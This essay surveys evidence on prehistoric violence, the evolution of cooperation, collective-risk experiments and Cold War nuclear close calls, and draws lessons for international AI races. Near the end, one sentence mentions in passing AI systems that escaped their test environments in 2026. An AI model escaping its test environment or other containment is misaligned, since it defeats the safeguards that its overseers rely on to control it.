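Modern records of war go back about 200 years, too short a time to show what people inherited from their ancestors. Anyone who thinks human nature will wreck cooperation on AI, as Edward O. Wilson's remark about paleolithic emotions might suggest, needs much older evidence. Researchers look for it in other mammals, ancient skeletons, and accounts of foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. They argue fiercely about what it shows, and Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, thinks this is because many people assume the answer has important implications for human nature today.

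### How often people killed each other

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, used only humans' place in the mammal family tree to predict how often people kill each other. The team gathered causes of death for 1,024 mammal species, covering more than four million deaths, and calculated the share of each species' deaths caused by its own members. The average was 0.3%. Related species tended to have similar shares. Bats and whales rarely kill their own kind, while primates do so fairly often. From this pattern, without using the measured human share, the team predicted that people would cause 2% of human deaths.

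They then compared the estimate with records from about 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present. In prehistoric bands and tribes, violence caused close to 2% of deaths. Most later periods were more violent, until the level fell markedly in the last 500 years. People in societies with states died by violence less often than estimated.

The 2% covers infanticide, cannibalism, murder, execution and war together, because the records for many species don't separate them, so it does not measure how warlike people are. The prediction is also loose, since chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally closely related to us, differ strongly in how often they kill each other. The recent fall in lethal violence, like the fall in homicide that Pinker describes, came too quickly for inherited tendencies to explain it. According to the University of Granada's account of the study, the way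 people organise their societies can reduce the violence they inherited.

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) gives a much higher figure for war alone. Bowles reviewed 34 sources on foragers, discarded data he found unreliable or unrepresentative, and kept 15 archaeological estimates and 8 from descriptions of living or recent peoples. War caused about 14% of deaths on average in each set. The individual estimates vary widely: 46% at one burial site in Nubia, 3% at another nearby, and zero at a site in Niger.

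Bowles lists biases that could make estimates of violence from skeletons too high or too low. Archaeologists may be more eager to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without. But most arrows leave no trace on a skeleton. American army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the 19th century found that fewer than a third had struck bone. Archaeologists also can't always tell from bones whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own group.

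If war alone killed 14% of prehistoric people, then 2% for every kind of killing is far too low. Gómez and colleagues think they found less violence than some earlier researchers because they included more populations and gave more weight to larger samples. The choice of sites probably matters more than the weighting here, because Bowles's average stays at 14% when he gives larger samples more weight.

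In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard sample that anthropologists use to compare cultures. They read the earliest good descriptions of each society and recorded all 148 killings they found. Of the 135 with clear details, 55% had one killer and one victim. Many motives were personal, such as jealousy, insults, stolen honey or revenge on a particular murderer.

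About a third of the killings (50) arose from disputes between groups, but 38 of the 50 took place among one people, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Without the Tiwi, the share falls to 15%. Ten of the 21 societies had no killings by more than one person, and three had no killings at all. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of this violence was homicide rather than war.

| | Sample | Measure | Result |
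|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez and colleagues | 1,024 mammal species, about 600 human populations | Share of all deaths caused by the same species | 2% predicted for humans, and about the same in prehistory |
| Bowles | 23 estimates for foragers | Share of all deaths caused by war | 14% |
| Fry and Söderberg | 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies | Share of killings that arose between groups | 34%, or 15% without the Tiwi |

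### Why the figures differ

Bowles's findings and those of Fry and Söderberg could both be true of the same society, because they measure different things. If 30 of every 100 people die by violence, 20 in personal quarrels and 10 in raids, then most killings are personal, but war still causes 10% of all deaths. The Tiwi are a similar case. Fry and Söderberg treat them as extreme, but in Bowles's data war caused 10% of Tiwi deaths, which is below his average.

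They also define war differently. Bowles counts any event in which several members of one group set out to harm somebody in another, whatever the motive. If three brothers kill a man from the next band because he murdered their father, Bowles calls it war, while Fry and Söderberg may call it personal revenge. Bowles's definition makes more sense for a theory of evolution, since the motive doesn't change who survives, but the motive is essential for judging whether foragers fought as communities against other communities.

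The samples differ too. Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, objects that Fry and Söderberg left out foragers who lived in settled communities, although these were common in the richest places before farming and some were extremely violent. He adds that states already claimed authority over all 21 societies in their sample when observers described them, and that the climate was far steadier than in the last ice age, when hungry strangers would have met more often. Fry and Söderberg object that Bowles counted people murdered by armed ranchers and settlers. He replies that only two of his 23 estimates include deaths in conflicts with people who weren't foragers, and that dropping them lowers his overall average from 14% to 13%.

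Bowles's objections are good reasons not to treat recent mobile bands as representative of all early humans. They don't support the claim that foragers everywhere raided their neighbours, which he says he never made. Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* overstated the evidence by treating the 148 killings as a case against the whole idea that war is ancient. The killings show that many societies had no war throughout the period when people were writing about them.

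Fry and Söderberg also explain why mobile bands would rarely fight. The bands are small, their members have relatives in neighbouring bands, nobody has the authority to order an attack, there is little worth stealing, and people who fall out can walk away. Almost none of these conditions apply to AI companies and governments. If the explanation is right, we can't infer much about an AI race from the peacefulness of mobile bands, even if it was typical of early humans.

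### Tempers and plans

The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, a planned attack in pursuit of a goal. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he argues that, compared with chimpanzees, people have very little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression. Chimpanzees fight within their own communities far more often than people in small-scale societies do, but by some estimates, attacks between groups kill a similar share of both.

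Wrangham thinks people became tamer because, over many generations, men conspired to kill violent bullies in their group, who then left fewer descendants. If so, the ability to plan a killing calmly would have made daily life more peaceful but also made raids and massacres easier to organise. The idea is hard to test. Fry and Söderberg classed only 3 of the 148 killings they studied as executions within a group, which gives the idea little support, though rare executions could still have mattered over thousands of generations.

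The distinction between lashing out and planned aggression is useful for thinking about AI even if Wrangham is wrong about its origin. A government that spends ten years on a weapons programme is acting deliberately, and so is a company that cuts safety work to release a model sooner. People's low tendency to lash out therefore offers little protection against such decisions, though it may help in a crisis that leaves leaders only minutes to respond. But planned aggression depends on what the planner expects to gain and lose. Chimpanzees usually attack strangers when they heavily outnumber them and face little risk. If people share that caution, inspectors or the threat of retaliation can make an attack less attractive.

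In May 1986 an international meeting of scientists in Seville adopted a statement denying that biology condemns people to war. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, adopted it three years later. The Seville Statement calls it scientifically incorrect to say that people inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors, or that genes programme war into human nature. The primatologist Frans de Waal welcomed its spirit but thought it tended to dismiss human nature altogether. Wrangham and Joseph Manson replied that natural selection had favoured aggression in particular circumstances, and that understanding those circumstances would make it easier to promote peace.

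Robert Hinde, who signed the statement, answered that genes make war possible but not inevitable, which Wrangham can accept. The two sides disagree about how much natural selection shaped war, but both think circumstances affect whether people fight, and a forecaster mostly needs to know about those circumstances.

Another signatory, David Adams, reported with Sarah Bosch that young people who think war is part of human nature are less likely to work for peace, though people who already want to work for peace may simply prefer the more hopeful belief. The finding resembles the argument that pessimism about AI races helps cause them.

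### How war could make people generous

Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. Each trait is hard to explain by itself. An altruist gives up something to help neighbours who may give nothing back, so selfish neighbours should have more children than the altruist. A hostile person misses out on trade and gets into dangerous fights.

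*The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, proposes that neither trait would have lasted without the other. Their computer simulation gives each person two traits. Everyone is either tolerant or parochial (hostile to outsiders), and either altruistic or not. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic will fight for their group. In outline, with the rules for conflict from Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, it works like this:

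1. There are 20 groups of 26 people, and at first everyone is tolerant and selfish. Random mutations introduce the other types.
2. Groups meet in pairs. If the tolerant shares of the two groups are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the meeting turns hostile with probability $1 - t_1 t_2$. In a friendly meeting, tolerant people gain from trade.
3. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Call that difference $d$.
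4. The group with more fighters wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$. Otherwise the war is a draw.
5. Fighters on both sides may die. The winners take the losers' territory and fill it with their own children.

Suppose one group is 60% fighters and 40% tolerant people, and another is 20% fighters and 80% tolerant people. Their meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%. Since *d* is 0.4, the chance of war is 27%, and the chance that the first group wipes out the second is 19%. If everyone in both groups were tolerant, they would never fight. But if everyone in one group is tolerant and nobody in the other is, every meeting turns hostile, so one group's tolerance isn't enough to secure peace. Two groups with equal shares of fighters don't go to war, because neither has an advantage.

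Altruists do worse than selfish people within their own group but help it win wars, which happen only if some people are parochial. Parochial people provoke fights that their group tends to lose unless it also has altruists willing to risk their lives. *With Love Comes War*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains that winners gain food and territory and so raise more children who resemble them. In the simulation, long peaceful periods dominated by tolerant, selfish people alternate with long violent ones dominated by parochial altruists.

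Bowles's 2009 paper works out how much war such a process needs. Let δ be the share of deaths caused by war, *n* the number of people in one generation of a group, and λ the extent to which having more altruists improves a group's chance of surviving a war. *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups instead of within them. Altruism can spread if it costs the altruist less than

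$$c^* = 4\lambda\delta\left(\frac{F}{1-F} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where the cost is a fraction of the altruist's expected number of surviving children. For Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Bowles uses an *F* of 0.04 and an *n* of 26, and he assumes that λ is 2. The limit is then about 0.64 times δ. If war caused 14% of deaths, people could have evolved to give up about 9% of their expected children for their group. That is a large sacrifice. Without competition between groups, a cost of only 3% would cut altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

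Gómez and colleagues attribute 2% of prehistoric deaths to killing of all kinds. If war accounted for all of those deaths, the limit falls to about 1.3%. The dispute over skeletons therefore matters more for how strong this kind of altruism could have become than for whether it could have evolved at all. But nobody can measure λ for prehistoric battles, and Bowles argues that war could have had this effect but doesn't show that it did.

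Experiments on living people support the idea that we favour insiders better than the idea that we are hostile to outsiders. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experimental results and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, mainly because they favour insiders and much less because they want to harm outsiders.

This implies that an AI race doesn't require selfish people. An engineer who works nights so that a hostile country won't build a dangerous system first is making a sacrifice for others. Appeals to conscience could even speed up the race if listeners think mostly of their own side. But people who favour their own side can still make a deal with outsiders, as long as the deal protects that side.

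### How people learned to cooperate with strangers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on culture than on genes. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that groups differ in their norms about marriage, sharing, punishment and religion, and that some norms help larger groups cooperate. These norms spread when a group conquers its neighbours, but also when it attracts migrants or outsiders copy it because it is successful. Over time, people come to cooperate with strangers whom their ancestors would have avoided or attacked.

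Culture has an advantage over genes here because migrants bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs, so neighbouring groups can intermarry and stay culturally distinct. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries in *Culture Rather than Genes Provides Greater Scope for the Evolution of Large-Scale Human Prosociality* and found that about 8% of the variation in people's stated values and beliefs lay between countries, against about 0.5% of their genetic variation. If we put those figures into Bowles's formula for very large groups, culture can sustain a sacrifice more than 15 times as large as genes can. Bowles agrees that his model applies even more strongly to culture.

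*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments in which people from 15 societies, including foragers, herders and wage earners, divided money with an anonymous stranger. People who bought more of their food in markets tended to offer more, and so did followers of a world religion. These are correlations, and fair-minded people may also be better at building markets. Still, the differences between societies are hard to explain if humans have a fixed attitude to strangers.

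Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks war caused much of the widening of cooperation. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), he and his colleagues simulated how large states spread across Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They assumed that the institutions that hold large populations together are a burden to maintain, and that societies keep them mainly where war is intense. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. When they left out the spread of military technology such as chariots and cavalry, it accounted for only 16%.

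Turchin's explanation is not much more comforting than Choi and Bowles's, since in both, people cooperate with more of their neighbours to beat somebody else. Nobody outside humanity is competing with it, so this mechanism can't produce an agreement that includes everyone. It might even strengthen two rival blocs that each cooperate well internally. Henrich's other routes, copying and migration, work without an enemy, but they need a successful example and usually a lot of time, and AI developers may have neither.

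The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had solved a shared problem without waiting for such slow changes. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation for a long time with others that had failed. She therefore had the failures to compare with, which many lists of encouraging precedents leave out. The lasting arrangements tended to meet eight conditions:

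1. People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
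7. Outside authorities let them make their own rules.
8. When a resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, with small bodies inside larger ones.

The Swiss village of Törbel is one of her examples. In 1517 the villagers agreed that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, and an official who caught someone with too many could fine him and keep half the fine.

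Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found the principles well supported. But most of the cases were local, and one community can learn from another's local failure. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and her colleagues warned that global problems are harder because of their scale, cultural diversity and accelerating change, that treaties generally bind only states that consent to them, and that people have only one globe to experiment with.

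### When everyone stands to lose

Ostrom's villagers could see a pasture wearing out and adjust their rules. Some dangers, however, do little harm until a group has already done too little to prevent them. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied this situation experimentally in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*.

Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and after each round they saw what everyone had paid. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance. If every player paid an equal share of the target, €20, each would be sure to keep the other €20.

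| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, players did better on average if nobody paid, so the groups that missed the target weren't being foolish. At 50%, the averages were equal. Reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and half the groups still failed, though they came close. At that level the game resembles the assurance game, except that players could make up for each other's shortfalls, which tempted each of them to wait for somebody else to pay.

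With only ten groups at each risk level, these rates are very imprecise. If the true chance of success were the same at 90% and 50% risk, a gap at least as large as 5 successes against 1 would occur about one time in seven. The gap between 5 and 0 is harder to explain by chance.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran a close variant in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, with a 50% risk throughout. When everyone started equal, half of their groups succeeded, compared with 1 in 10 in the original. One possible reason is that the rules made everybody pay a fair share in the first three rounds, so the fund already held €36 when players began choosing what to pay. When some players started richer than others, 2 groups in 10 succeeded. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they meant to pay, 7 in 10 succeeded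 with equal starts and 6 in 10 with unequal ones. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the rules, so it would be unwise to apply any single rate to the real world.

In *Intra- and Intergenerational Discounting in the Climate Game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) changed who would benefit from a group's success. Every group failed when the reward was money to plant trees that would mainly benefit future generations.

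In all these games, the players knew exactly how much was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*. They gave each member of a ten-person group 20 chips to contribute, ten that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

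Players could propose a target and pledge contributions before they paid. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The incentives explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is one chip short, a player can spend €1 on the last chip and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains 15 cents from the lower risk plus the usual 5 cents, which is less than the €1 it costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

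The same calculation suggests how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. The extra chip is worth €1 to its owner only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large. A modest improvement in knowledge could therefore make a large difference, but only if it brings the uncertainty below that line. Nobody knows how far developers can push AI before they lose control of it, or whether there is a sharp threshold, so these results are discouraging for anyone who expects shared fear to be enough to make people cooperate.

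### From volunteers to governments

A few students with €40 each are a poor model of a government, because they don't answer to voters, generals or investors, and losing has few consequences for them. Leaders also aren't a random sample of people. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) had 102 experienced policy and business leaders play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The leaders were more likely than students or members of the public to reject low offers. If they behave similarly in treaty talks, they may turn down a deal that would benefit their country because they think it is unfair.

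*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed decades of experiments and found that groups generally compete harder against other groups than individuals do against individuals. Success rates among individual students may therefore overstate how often states and companies would succeed. They may also understate it, since governments can hire inspectors, sign contracts and take years to negotiate, and the students could not.

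Inherited dispositions are an even weaker basis for a forecast. A company's decision to train a larger model goes through investors, lawyers and a board, and people with identical instincts will decide differently if those groups reward different choices. We therefore can't predict a reckless AI race just because humans are violent, or a treaty just because they are cooperative.

The incentives in the experiments apply to governments better than the success rates do. An uncertain threshold weakens the reason to contribute for anyone who weighs their own costs against their own benefits, and finance ministers do this at least as carefully as students. The uncertainty would matter less to a government whose own restraint largely determined the outcome, or to one that cared about everybody's losses as much as its own.

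People can replace an unknown threshold with a limit they choose, but they have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could propose a target, but cooperation still collapsed because there was no penalty for falling short. The limit on cows in Törbel was a rough guess at how many the pasture could support. It lasted because neighbours could count each other's cows and an official profited from fining cheaters.

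## Whether avoiding nuclear war took skill or luck

The students in those experiments could lose at most €40. Governments have faced the risk of a real shared catastrophe, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the New York Times that thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. The arsenals grew, but no thermonuclear war occurred. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 a stunning achievement or, if not an achievement, stunning good fortune.

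Part of the argument over the Cold War comes from mixing up two meanings of luck. Luck can mean that the odds were bad and people escaped anyway. It can also mean that the outcome depended on something nobody controlled, even if the odds were good. A driver who crosses a quiet junction with his eyes shut is lucky in this second sense, because he will probably survive, but not through skill.

### Why nobody used the bomb

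The political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited deterrence with preventing nuclear war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with Scott Sagan, he argued that no government could gain enough by attacking a nuclear-armed state to justify the cities it might lose. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge who would win. With nuclear weapons, they don't need to predict the outcome precisely, because even a small chance of retaliation should deter them. Waltz therefore thought that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer.

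Deterrence can explain why Washington and Moscow never attacked each other. It has more trouble with wars against countries that had no bomb. Schelling mentions Truman facing the Chinese army in Korea, Nixon in Vietnam, Israel facing Egyptian beachheads in 1973, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands. Some of the opponents had nuclear-armed friends, so fear of a wider war may have played a part, but nobody was likely to retaliate on behalf of Argentina. (There were also ordinary military reasons for restraint, since a nuclear bomb is a poor weapon against scattered guerrillas.)

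Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) offers a different explanation. She follows American decisions from 1945 through Korea and Vietnam to the 1991 Gulf War, and argues that officials came to see nuclear use as wrong in itself, whether or not anyone could retaliate. Scholars call this norm the nuclear taboo.

Some of the best evidence for a moral restraint on using nuclear weapons comes from people who wanted to remove it. In 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the moral distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and that the government should break it down. Later that year Eisenhower approved a policy of considering nuclear weapons to be as available as other munitions. In 1955 he said in public that he saw no reason not to use them against military targets, as one would use a bullet, but he never used them.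 Schelling thinks such statements were more exhortation than policy. Dulles is very unlikely to have campaigned against a restraint that didn't exist.

In 1964 Lyndon Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and he appealed to "19 peril-filled years" in which no country had used one. Schelling interprets this record as an investment that grew each year and that any president would lose by using a nuclear weapon.

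The horror of mass destruction can't fully explain the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, because by about 1960 engineers could make them less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling's explanation is that "none" is easier to recognise as a limit than "only small ones", which has no natural stopping place. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, argued that it would blur this line, and the Carter administration did not go ahead with it. In the 1970s American arms controllers even dismissed without argument a plan to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns.

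The Soviet Union seems to have accepted the limit while denying it. Throughout the 1960s its official line was that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war. NATO was building up its conventional forces at the same time, and Schelling considers this parallel buildup one of the most important arms understandings of the Cold War, although neither side signed anything. If he is right, both rivals spent heavily to keep nuclear war avoidable. But armies also buy conventional weapons because they expect to win with them, so the spending isn't clear proof of cooperation.

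The taboo also can't explain how non-use began. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, there was no long tradition of non-use to protect. American and South Korean troops retreated to the area around Pusan, and it seemed they might be unable to hold out or evacuate. The landing at Inchon rescued them before anyone learned whether Truman would have used the bomb. Schelling doesn't recall Americans worrying much about setting a precedent. He says nobody knows whether Nixon would have held back if Truman hadn't. Using the bomb in Korea might have deepened the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have made nuclear weapons look like effective tools. The taboo may therefore exist because things happened to go well in a few early years.

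### Whether the public would object

If the nuclear taboo is strong, ordinary people should oppose using nuclear weapons even when they would be militarily effective. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. Support for using nuclear weapons rose sharply when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies.

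That fear is close to Johnson's reasoning. A tradition that people keep out of self-interest can still last a long time, but it is less secure than a moral prohibition because people may drop it once a war seems likely to bring heavy enough losses.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a more extreme case, an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States faced a choice like Truman's in 1945. It could continue a ground offensive that might kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or try to end the war by killing Iranian civilians from the air. According to War on the Rocks, Americans preferred an air strike that killed 100,000 civilians to the ground offensive, whether the weapons were nuclear or conventional. They preferred the ground offensive to a strike that killed 2 million, or 100 civilians for each soldier saved. Even so, Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying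 that 60% would approve of killing the 2 million.

These answers fit together because people often support a president's wartime decision that they wouldn't have made themselves. The 60% suggests that public opinion would do little to stop a president who had decided on a massacre, but not that the public would demand one.

Other surveys have mixed results. Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37% to 54% supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when a friendly foreign country did the bombing. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so the experiments left out deterrence. But in a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. People may sincerely endorse that rule but make an exception when a researcher gives them a reason.

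Scholars disagree about how much this matters. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford centre where Sagan works, says the newer research examines how strong the taboo is and when it weakens, without rejecting the idea of a taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence impressive but contested, and argues that problems in the underlying theory limit what anyone can learn from it about the future. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. It finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons and warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis.

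That warning is reasonable, but people answering a questionnaire have no allies to consult and no responsibility for the result. Leaders have declined real opportunities to use nuclear weapons, including a president who said he saw no objection to using them. The surveys do weaken the idea that voters held those leaders back.

### Three close calls

Deterrence and the taboo both influence deliberate decisions, but a war could also start because somebody mistakenly believes it has already started. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) guesses that this is the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin, and lists close calls caused by computer faults, power failures, bad intelligence, navigation errors and a bomber crash.

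On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then talked to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and the submarine surfaced. Orlov's account is less clear about Arkhipov's role than the popular version, in which he alone refused consent and saved the world. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever came close to firing.

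On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Interceptors took off, and crews prepared for war. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The following June a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

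On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were terrible, since Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles and because he distrusted the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

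Tegmark points out that Petrov departed from protocol, which a computer in his place would not have done, and fears that automation will remove this kind of judgement. The NORAD case supports his argument less, because the officers there caught a computer's mistake largely by following a routine for checking it.

### How close they were

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, reviewed 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It concluded that individuals had repeatedly prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against their instructions, and that the risk of nuclear use was higher than people had thought.

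Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) explains why extra safeguards may not solve the problem. Complicated systems can fail in ways nobody planned for, and a safeguard is one more part that can fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin then rang the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

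Safeguards also protect less when they fail together. If two independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, both will miss one in 100. But if they rely on the same faulty data, the second might miss half of the false alarms that got past the first, so both would miss one in 20.

Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the Chatham House review, argues that scholars and officials overestimate how much control leaders had over these crises. An outcome that everybody wanted can look like good management afterwards, even if it depended on an officer's mood or a message arriving in time. This is luck in the second sense, which doesn't require terrible odds.

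Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, thinks the danger has been exaggerated. In *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) he reviews the reported close calls and argues that caution and working safeguards explain the outcome better than luck does. The Petrov case makes this plausible. If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors could still have waited a few minutes to check it against ground radars, which would have found no missiles. Savitsky's order could have led to a general nuclear war only if someone had fired the torpedo and Washington had then responded with nuclear weapons.

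Each incident therefore shows both that one safeguard failed and that a later one worked. An incident should be more frightening if fewer safeguards remained, but people rarely agree on how many did. The same problem arises with the AI systems that escaped their test environments in 2026.

Some arithmetic helps to limit the guesses. Suppose there were ten independent incidents, each with a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of escaping all ten is

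$$0.75^{10} \approx 5.6\%.$$

If ten crises each had a 25% chance of causing nuclear war, the world would escape all ten about 6% of the time, so either the world was very lucky or 25% is too high. If the chance was 1% each time, the world would escape all ten about 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 94% confident in the 1% figure.

That favours Tertrais, but only against the most alarming estimates. At a 5% risk of nuclear war per incident, the world would escape all ten 60% of the time. The record easily fits that figure, which still implies a 40% chance of nuclear war. The incidents also may not have been independent. If a single trait, such as officers' general reluctance to believe a warning, determined the outcome of all ten, then a 25% chance of disaster would leave a 75% chance of escaping them all, however many there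 were.

### What 81 quiet years can show

A simpler method is to ignore the incidents and count the years without nuclear use. If the annual chance of nuclear use has always been *r*, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − *r*)^81. The last column below shows how likely each of the three risks would seem to someone who thought them equally likely in 1945 and then updated on those 81 years.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Probability of this risk, given those years |
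|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% | 32% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1% |

The record is strong evidence against a high risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 50% per decade, which is lower than Snow claimed, the world would have had about a 1% chance of getting from 1960 to today without one. At the 95% confidence level, 81 years without nuclear war rule out a constant annual risk above about 3.6%.

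Surviving those years is only weak evidence that the risk is low rather than moderate, as in the earlier comparison of 0.1% with 1%. Tegmark mentions guesses of the annual chance that humanity wipes itself out that range from 1% down to 0.01%, with some higher. Surviving 81 years is only a little over twice as likely at 0.01% as at 1%, even though the risks differ a hundredfold. Anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny must therefore be relying on something else, such as a belief in deterrence.

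To get a single figure, a forecaster can use the formula that Russell's chicken used, which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* quiet years and no others, it puts the chance of nuclear use in the next year at

$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{83} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Like the chicken, anyone who uses the rule assumes that the risk is constant and that, given this risk, what happens in one year doesn't affect another. They also start out thinking every level of risk equally likely, which is strange because it makes a risk between 90% and 91% as plausible as one below 1%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high risks and lowers the estimate to 0.6%. Keeping the equal weights but counting 1945 as a year in which somebody used nuclear weapons gives 2.4%. The rule gives a reasonable rough figure when one knows nothing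 else, but people know a fair amount about nuclear weapons.

They know, for instance, that the risk has changed. Tegmark thinks it fell after 1990 and may have risen again since. More accurate missiles make a first strike more tempting, and missiles from submarines can reach most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, which leaves little time to check a warning. If the annual risk was 3% for the 17 years up to the Cuban crisis and 0.3% for the 64 years since, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 81 years was 49%. A constant annual risk of just under 0.9% would give the same chance. We can't tell from the record which history is right, but today's risk would be about three times as high if it had stayed constant.

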